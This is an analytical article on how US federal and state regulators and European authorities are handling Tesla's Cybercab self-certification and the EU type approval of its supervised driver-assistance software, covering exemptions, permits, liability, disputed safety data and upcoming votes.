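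Tesla could also have used temporary controls to certify the Cybercab. NHTSA asks whether it did, and whether a person can drive the car with such controls attached. If Tesla used them, the car may have met the standards when tested, but Tesla would have to explain why it was allowed to remove them. A separate law bars manufacturers from knowingly disabling equipment that they installed to meet a standard. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) notes that the order doesn't establish that Tesla did this.

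Tesla's answers were due on 30 September. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla replied, but that the public version is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Tesla has a better argument about the brake pedal than the ones NHTSA anticipated.

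Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, told investors that Tesla had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and regarded the agency as a partner, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). But Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told Ars Technica that the agency is probably "super frustrated with Tesla", as quoted in Bode's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026). She argues that NHTSA had already shown with Zoox that it expects companies to use the exemption process.

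### What happened when Zoox tried the same thing

In 2022 Zoox certified that its pod met federal safety standards without an exemption, as Tesla has done for the Cybercab. NHTSA opened an inquiry, and the standoff lasted about two years until Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios. In August 2025 NHTSA granted a first, limited exemption and closed the inquiry after Zoox dropped its claim to comply, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

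Zoox needed a second exemption to charge for rides. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March, took comments until 10 April and granted the exemption on 30 July. The exemption covers eight standards and runs to 31 July 2028 (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*).

The exemption also gives NHTSA continuing control through "Operational Authorizations", which the agency will issue to Zoox and can expand as the technology develops. Tesla's self-certification has no such conditions. If it stands, Tesla can build as many Cybercabs as it likes and put them into any state that allows them.

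The cap of 2,500 exempt cars a year would not have limited Tesla in 2026, because it had certified only about 1,000 Cybercabs. The cap would matter later, because Musk's strategy depends on making millions of them, according to Axios. An exemption would also have required Tesla to admit that the car doesn't comply, and probably to wait. General Motors asked for one in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle without manual controls, and abandoned the vehicle in 2024 before NHTSA decided. CBT News reports that GM cited regulatory uncertainty as one reason. Zoox's faster approval suggests that the process has improved since then, which weakens Tesla's best excuse for avoiding it.

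### What NHTSA can do next

NHTSA could accept Tesla's reasoning and close the case. If it decides that the Cybercab breaks a standard, it can press Tesla to recall the cars or order a recall after a public hearing. Tesla could petition the agency to excuse the breach as inconsequential for safety. Otherwise it would have to repair or replace the cars, or refund their buyers. A repair would be far harder than in Tesla's usual recalls, because a software update can't add a brake pedal.

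Lambert describes the penalties for failing to answer the order as "up to $139 million", but the fine is at most $27,874 a day, so a single continuing violation would take nearly 14 years to reach that maximum. Fines for the cars themselves could add up faster, because each non-compliant vehicle legally counts as a separate violation. At $27,874 each, fines on 1,000 Cybercabs would total about $28 million, slightly less per car than the $29,990 Tesla plans to charge buyers. A ban on adding more cars would hurt the company more than these fines.

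Axios calls Tesla's choice a game of chicken, in which the company bets that its interpretation of the rules will survive or that Washington will change them before the dispute matters. When NHTSA announced the audit, it said it was working on eight sets of rule changes and hoped to finish within months, but that existing standards would remain in force until then.

### The proposed rules and Congress

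The proposal for Standard 135 would drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles "designed never to be operated by a human", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. The required stopping distances would stay the same, but companies would use a different test to show that they meet them. The brakes would have to respond to a system inside the vehicle, so a car that could brake only on a signal from outside would not qualify, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains.

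Under that wording, Tesla could have trouble describing a car as never operated by a human if its employees sometimes operate it. Its remote staff can steer and brake a Robotaxi, and NHTSA is asking whether people can drive a Cybercab with temporary controls. Tesla would presumably reply that these are ways of recovering a car that normally drives itself, and NHTSA could write the final rule to allow that.

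NHTSA has also proposed changes to the standards for transmissions, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and tyre labels, and has announced plans to change those for controls, lighting, mirrors and stability control. It expects that companies may no longer need exemptions once all the changes are finished. New rules would not automatically excuse Cybercabs that Tesla had already built, because a car normally has to meet the standards in force on the day it was made. But NHTSA would have less reason to recall cars over a rule it had just abolished.

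None of these changes would show that a car drives well. A car could meet the brake rule by stopping when commanded, even if it couldn't recognise a child in the road. NHTSA has begun work on separate standards for driving ability, but until it adopts them it will have to rely on its power to investigate defects after something has gone wrong.

Congress could raise the cap directly. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised it in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year, but a companion bill stalled in the Senate. In February 2026 a House subcommittee approved a new bill of the same name that would raise the cap to 90,000. Musk has lobbied for a national framework, CBT News reports. The cap was still 2,500 in September, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

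### Permission to operate in Texas, Florida and Nevada

Federal standards govern how companies build cars, while the states decide who may drive, or run a car with no driver, on their roads. A 2017 Texas law let companies run cars without a human inside if the cars could obey traffic laws, carried a data recorder and insurance, and had driving systems that met federal standards. It also barred cities from making their own rules. Companies did not have to apply for a permit or show test results, so Tesla needed no state approval to start service in Austin in June 2025.

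Since 28 May 2026, a second law, Senate Bill 2807, has required any company that carries passengers or goods without a driver to have authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The company must declare that its cars meet the earlier conditions and can reach a safe stop if the driving system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The department can suspend, restrict or revoke the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. Tesla has kept driverless cars on Texas streets since 28 May, which is lawful only with this authorisation.

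The Texas application, much like federal certification, rests mainly on the company's own declarations, including one that its driving system complies with federal standards. If NHTSA ruled against the Cybercab, Texas officials would therefore have grounds to reconsider Tesla's permission for it, though probably not for the Model Y.

Florida, unlike Texas, doesn't require a permit for driverless cars, but it requires ride services to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. Nevada has been stricter. Tesla asked to run 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas and received permission for 10 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). This is the clearest case of a state holding Tesla back, though Tesla could not have supplied 5,000 cars, which was almost four times its whole Robotaxi fleet in December.

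### California's sequence of permits

California requires companies to qualify for driverless operation in stages, under two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services.

| Stage | DMV | Public Utilities Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in the car | Permit to test with a driver | Pilot permit to carry passengers without fares |
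| Nobody in the car | Permit to test without a driver | Driverless pilot permit, also without fares |
| Public service | Deployment permit | Deployment permit, which allows fares |

Waymo has completed the whole sequence. Tesla holds only the DMV's permit to test with a driver and an ordinary charter-carrier permit from the commission, the kind a limousine company might hold. Its Bay Area cars therefore have human drivers who use FSD (Supervised). California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, so the state treats these cars as ordinary vehicles with a driver-assistance feature. Tesla can charge fares for them without the autonomous-vehicle permits, but it must keep a driver in each car.

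The rules keep Tesla from removing those drivers, but Tesla has hardly tried to meet the requirements and has logged almost no autonomous test miles in the state. In its 2025 draft of new regulations, the DMV proposed at least 50,000 test miles for cars at each testing stage. Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would cover that in 25 days. Tesla would also have to submit evidence and wait for decisions, which could take much longer, but it has yet to start the process.

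One possible reason is that Tesla dislikes California's disclosure requirements, since it keeps most of its safety data private elsewhere. It may also prefer to work in states that require less, or it may expect to fail, because California requires a company to present evidence of safety before it removes the driver. A Cybercab would face another obstacle there, since the DMV requires a driverless car to meet federal standards or have an exemption from them.

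### Selling Cybercabs to individuals

Tesla is offering Cybercabs to buyers while NHTSA is still investigating whether it may sell them. On the day of the Austin launch, Tesla opened an online form for companies interested in buying fleets, according to Teslarati's *Tesla hints its already prepping for Cybercab fleet orders*. In October, Moravy said Tesla wanted to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026 and would "start small", Dow reports. Musk confirmed in December that a few private buyers would get one that month.

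The car can carry these owners only inside Tesla's geofences, and without controls they can't drive it beyond the boundary themselves. A buyer who moves to another city would have to transport the car by lorry. If Tesla stopped serving the area or lost its state permission, the car couldn't legally go anywhere.

The federal case also creates the risk of a recall, which would mainly affect Tesla's own fleet because the company owns most Cybercabs. Tesla would owe any buyers a free remedy, and might well refund them in full. Selling only a few cars at first limits that exposure, so it makes sense for legal reasons as well as the technical ones Musk gave.

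### Who is liable when nobody is driving

When FSD (Supervised) runs a red light, the driver is responsible. In a driverless car, the law has to assign that responsibility to somebody else. The 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator, whether or not that person is in the car. For a Robotaxi, that owner is Tesla. The buyer of a private Cybercab owns the vehicle but depends on Tesla for the software, and it is less obvious who owns the system. Since July 2026, California has let police send a notice of violation to the company behind a driverless car.

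The Texas rule covers only traffic and motor-vehicle laws and does not determine who pays compensation after a crash. An injured person would most likely sue the manufacturer for a defective design, as the Key Largo victims did. Tesla owed a third of the compensation in that case because the jury put most of the blame on the driver. If a similar crash happened with nobody driving, Tesla could owe the full $129 million unless another road user, or someone responsible for maintaining the car, shared the blame.

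Private ownership complicates liability. A Cybercab's owner might ignore a dirty camera or a worn tyre, and Tesla would then argue that the owner shares the blame. Florida courts have long held owners liable for the negligence of people they allow to drive their cars, but it is uncertain how they would apply that doctrine to software. Federal certification would not settle liability, because a car that meets every federal safety standard can still be defective under state law. A false certificate would help the victims' case.

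### How much the rules have slowed Tesla

Texas did not require a monitor in Tesla's cars, but Tesla kept one in every Austin car for the first seven months. Tesla executives said in July 2026 that reliability was limiting the expansion. Tesla's driverless mileage has grown much faster since the new authorisation requirement took effect in May, so there is little sign that the permit slowed the company.

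Customers' cars are even stronger evidence. A Model Y has a steering wheel and pedals and already meets federal standards, so Tesla needs no exemption to release Unsupervised for it. Texas requires authorisation for commercial services but not for an owner's private trips. So Tesla could have offered Unsupervised to owners in Texas well before now if the software had been ready. Instead, in October it moved the expected date to mid-2027.

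The rules have had more effect in Nevada and California. Nevada cut Tesla's request by 99.8%, and California requires permits to remove the driver, which Tesla hasn't sought. These limits matter less than they otherwise would because Tesla hasn't proved that its cars can drive safely in either state, so it can't blame the states for the delay.

Federal law didn't delay the Cybercab's launch, but it could restrict the car just as Tesla tries to build it in large numbers. If NHTSA ruled against Tesla, the company could keep expanding with Model Ys or apply for an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 Cybercabs a year. Without an exemption, it couldn't use the cheaper car it designed for the service until the new standards took effect.

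## The European approval of Tesla's supervised system

In the European Union, unlike in the United States, Tesla needed an authority's permission before customers could use FSD (Supervised). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave permission on 10 April 2026, but only for the Netherlands. By late November, 12 of the 27 member states allowed the system. A committee of all 27 may vote on 15 December on whether to approve it across the EU, but approval would cover it only as a Level 2 system.

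### Type approval and the exemption for new functions

Under type approval, a manufacturer applies to one member state's authority, whose approval is normally valid across the EU. RDW, the Dutch authority, issues about 50,000 approvals a year.

Tesla's system doesn't fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which sets the rules for Level 2 systems. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, identifies the main difference in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). Tesla's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in towns and on country roads while it starts manoeuvres, such as lane changes, by itself. ETSC believes this goes beyond what even the next set of amendments to the regulation would allow. Other carmakers had approval for similar functions only on motorways. BMW drivers may take their hands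 off the wheel on motorways while the car changes lanes, and Ford obtained an exemption for its hands-free BlueCruise system.

Tesla used the same exemption as Ford, under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. It covers new technology that conflicts with existing rules but is at least as safe as they require. One country's authority grants a provisional approval, which other countries may recognise on their own territory. The European Commission then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it in the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles.

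A yes vote would make the approval valid in every member state. It would also oblige the Commission, under Article 40, to start adapting the rules, so other carmakers could eventually offer the same functions without an exemption. If the committee rejects the draft, the national approvals lapse after six months, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). Each time another country recognizes the approval, a rejection becomes more awkward, because more owners would lose a function they already use.

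### What the Dutch authority tested

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff spent over 3,000 hours on more than 1,000 test runs, on test tracks and public roads, in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. It compared Tesla's test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system, and its data experts checked Tesla's statistical analysis.

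That distance, 1.8 million kilometres, is too short to measure a crash rate. According to Tesla's European figures, manually driven Teslas have about one collision every 2.1 million kilometres, so a car no safer than those would cover 1.8 million kilometres without a collision about two times in five. RDW's tests could show that the system follows the rules and handles difficult scenes, but they couldn't show that it prevents crashes, let alone deaths.

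RDW has also toned down its safety claim. In April it described the system as safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In its June explanation, RDW described the system as "at least as safe" as the others.

Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep their eyes on the road and be able to take over immediately. A driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings temporarily loses access to the system. Tesla must send RDW safety data every month instead of once a year. The approval covers only cars with the AI4 computer, which excludes HW3 cars.

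By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW, which did not define "relevant". Even at the low collision rate that Tesla later reported for European customers, that distance would produce nearly three collisions on average, with about a 6% chance of none. Tesla claimed that month that Dutch cars had 3.5 times fewer collisions with the system, which implies that some occurred. RDW may therefore have excluded some collisions, perhaps because the system didn't cause them.

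### Pressure and secrecy

Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes the exchanges with RDW, the Dutch regulator. In November 2024 a Tesla employee wrote that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership", which would judge RDW's goodwill by whether it met that date. In April 2025 Tesla refused to pay a €365,000 bill for five months of work until it received an hour-by-hour account for each RDW employee. A week later, someone at RDW invited Tesla to suggest how RDW might reduce its effort.

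Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to watch the tests. RDW offered to monitor some of the tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details".

The reply about updates is more troubling than the dispute over the bill, because an update can change how an approved car drives. Billing disputes are unremarkable when manufacturers have to pay for their own examinations. Five specialists in automated-vehicle regulation who read the exchanges for Reuters raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW answered that contact with manufacturers is routine and doesn't compromise its independence, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), which carries the Reuters investigation.

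Tesla also asked RDW to keep every document from the safety assessment confidential, and in April 2025 it sought confirmation that the authority would "never" release any of them. RDW has released none of the evidence behind its decision. It says it is protecting trade secrets and did not withhold the evidence because Tesla asked, IT之家 reports. Six other European authorities, among them those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to publish test data, including what RDW sent them.

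*Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (EV Magazine, 2026) quotes RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively". RDW must by law protect commercial secrets, but it could publish much more than it has. It could report how many of the 1,000 test runs the system failed, and in what conditions, without revealing much about how Tesla's software works. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check RDW's conclusion or the suspicion that Tesla softened the review.

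### The safety figures Tesla gave regulators

*Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla presented its American crash statistics to Swedish and Dutch regulators. Researchers called the statistics misleading, mainly because the statistics compared Tesla's airbag crashes with milder crashes in other cars. *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026) reports that RDW and the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, rejected the claim that Tesla had misled the authority. RDW also said that it did not rely on Tesla's data. Since it did use Tesla's European driving data, that statement makes sense only if it refers to the American figures.

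In April 2026 Tesla sent regulators across the EU an "evidence dashboard" that included a European study comparing Tesla's own engineering drivers, using the system, with ordinary owners driving manually. The test cars had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted behaviours it treated as signs of danger, including honking, failing to indicate, braking hard and cornering hard.

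Seven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters considered honking and indicator use poor measures of crash risk. Hard braking is a better measure, but researchers haven't firmly established how it relates to crashes. Using trained employees as drivers is also a problem, since they know the system's weaknesses better than most customers. All seven concluded that the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes, which is Tesla's central claim.

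Tesla replaced this weak comparison in September with collision counts from European customers, which are better evidence. But by then regulators in several countries had recognised the Dutch approval, relying heavily on RDW's unpublished work.

### Speeding, ice and the name

Regulators disagreed most sharply about Speed Offset, a setting that let drivers tell the car to exceed the posted limit by up to 50%. Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, wrote in April that he was "quite surprised" the system could speed. Another Swedish body, the Transport Administration, recommended on 30 April that Sweden vote no unless Tesla removed the function, according to Reuters' *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*.

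Just Auto reports that Denmark and Estonia approved the system anyway because the driver remains responsible for the speed. An ordinary car also lets its driver speed, but the driver has to keep pressing the accelerator or set the cruise control, while Tesla's software would keep speeding through a town after the driver had chosen the setting once. A car doing 75 km/h in a 50 km/h street needs about 62 metres to stop, compared with 35 metres at the limit, assuming a 1.5-second reaction and hard braking.

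Under pressure from Germany, France and others, Tesla cut the maximum speed offset to 10%. Jakobi says the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts, drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and inattentive drivers are warned sooner. At 55 km/h, which is 10% over a 50 km/h limit, the stopping distance is about 40 metres.

The new cap works only if the car reads the speed limit correctly. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety group, recorded speeds up to 50% above the legal limit in its tests. Some of that speeding may reflect the old setting, but the group also found that the system often misreads speed limits. If a car reads a 30 km/h limit as 50 km/h, a 10% offset allows 55 km/h, which is 83% above the legal limit.

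Nordic officials also worried about winter. In January Jukka Juhola, of Finland's transport agency, asked other regulators whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on "icy 80 km/h roads", according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Others asked how the car would respond to a moose. A car on ice might slow at only 1.5 metres per second squared, so stopping from 80 km/h takes about 200 metres, roughly three times as far as on a dry road. A driver who takes over late is therefore much less likely to avoid a crash.

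RDW tested in extreme weather but hasn't published any results for ice. Finland has since recognised the Dutch approval, so its officials were evidently reassured, but they haven't said publicly what reassured them. Norway has also raised concerns, but it isn't an EU member and has no vote.

Some officials viewed the system favorably. Frank Schack Rasmussen, a Danish regulator, for example, wrote that Teslas "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour, though such drives are too short to reveal rare mistakes.

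Nordin had also asked in January whether the name Full Self-Driving misled buyers, and the German transport ministry raised the same objection. In October, Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, which is a more accurate name for a Level 2 system.

### Whether drivers will keep watching

ETSC's most serious objection is that drivers may come to trust the system too much. The NTSB concluded in March that overreliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes. ETSC asked RDW how it had assessed this risk over days, weeks and months of use. RDW's published answer is that the car monitors its driver strictly. But in the Munich simulator experiment, most drivers whose system had worked flawlessly until it failed reacted late or not at all to the failure, despite a similar monitor.

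ETSC also wants to know whether RDW took account of the American investigations into red lights and poor visibility. RDW says the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. That is a good reason not to apply American crash rates to Europe, but both versions rely on cameras that the sun can blind, and a difference in software doesn't by itself show that Tesla has fixed this fault.

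ETSC also objects to the procedure. It argues that because a yes vote would trigger changes to Regulation 171, the committee would be making policy for every carmaker behind closed doors, with no formal role for outside groups. It wants a public debate and more evidence from Dutch roads first. If the system really does make attentive drivers safer, as the September figures suggest, waiting would delay that benefit. But the 12 countries that already allow it could supply much of the evidence while the others wait.

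### The votes Tesla needs

Approval requires a qualified majority of at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Lithuania and Estonia were the first to follow the Dutch, and Italy became the twelfth country to allow the system in November. Prior describes Tesla as three votes short, but recognition doesn't commit a country to vote yes, and Estonia was still undecided after recognising the approval. The 12 countries are also mostly small. The table uses 2025 population estimates and assumes that every country named votes yes.

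| Countries voting yes | Number | Share of EU population | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 that allow the system | 12 | 29% | No |
| Those 12, Germany and France | 14 | 62% | No |
| Those 14 and Greece | 15 | Just under 65% | No |
| Those 14 and Poland | 15 | 71% | Yes |
| Those 14 and Spain | 15 | 73% | Yes |

Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, backed rapid EU-wide approval in October, after agreeing the 10% speed margin with Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused the system in July (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*). In September France said it would run its own tests, but on 4 December Tabarot announced that it would vote yes. His ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads (Claims Journal, 2026,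 *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*).

Even with both countries in favour, Tesla needs at least one more. Spain, Poland or Romania alone would be enough, and two smaller countries together could also be enough. Sweden's vote is uncertain because Tesla has reduced the speeding function but not removed it. In June a Transport Administration spokesperson expected Sweden to vote yes only if Tesla removed the function, Claims Journal reported, but the agency that casts Sweden's vote had not yet decided.

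The committee has repeatedly postponed the decision. It discussed the system on 5 May and 30 June without voting, and a vote expected in October slipped to December. The December meeting then moved from the 1st to the 7th and finally to the 15th, without explanation, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). The meeting's draft agenda is the first to list a possible vote. According to a Commission letter reported by Jakobi, all parties still considered technical changes necessary, so another delay is possible. Musk said on 3 December that he expected approval that month.

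### China's faster decision

China has handled much the same software with less public argument. Tesla launched a less advanced version there in February 2025 and quickly suspended it pending regulatory approval. Regulators asked for a new name, and Tesla chose Tesla Assisted Driving. On 4 December 2026 Tesla began extending the system from highways to city driving for Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). Drivers must supervise it, and cars built before 2023 don't qualify. The rollout starts with ten models, 界面新闻's *特斯拉辅助驾驶落地中国市场，首批覆盖10款车型* (2026) reports. The day before, Musk had said full approval in China would probably come that month, so it isn't clear whether the update is that approval or a step towards it. In both China and Europe, the system requires supervision, has a more modest name and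 is available only on newer cars. The European process was secretive, but it has at least exposed disagreements between regulators and forced Tesla to publish more of its crash data.

### What driverless cars would still need

Even a unanimous vote in favour on 15 December would not let European owners stop watching the road or let Tesla open a Robotaxi service. A driverless Tesla would need separate approval under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. Tesla would have to show that the system can do all the driving within its operational design domain and reach a safe stop without human help. Pinsent Masons explains that the approval would also be for small series only, which limits how many cars of each type a manufacturer can register in a year. The vehicle-approval law set that limit at 1,500 passenger cars, fewer than Tesla would need to run Robotaxis in a few large cities.

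Each member state decides whether and where driverless cars may operate on its roads, so Tesla would also need national permission. It couldn't certify a Cybercab itself and start carrying passengers while a regulator reviewed its reasoning, as it did in Austin.
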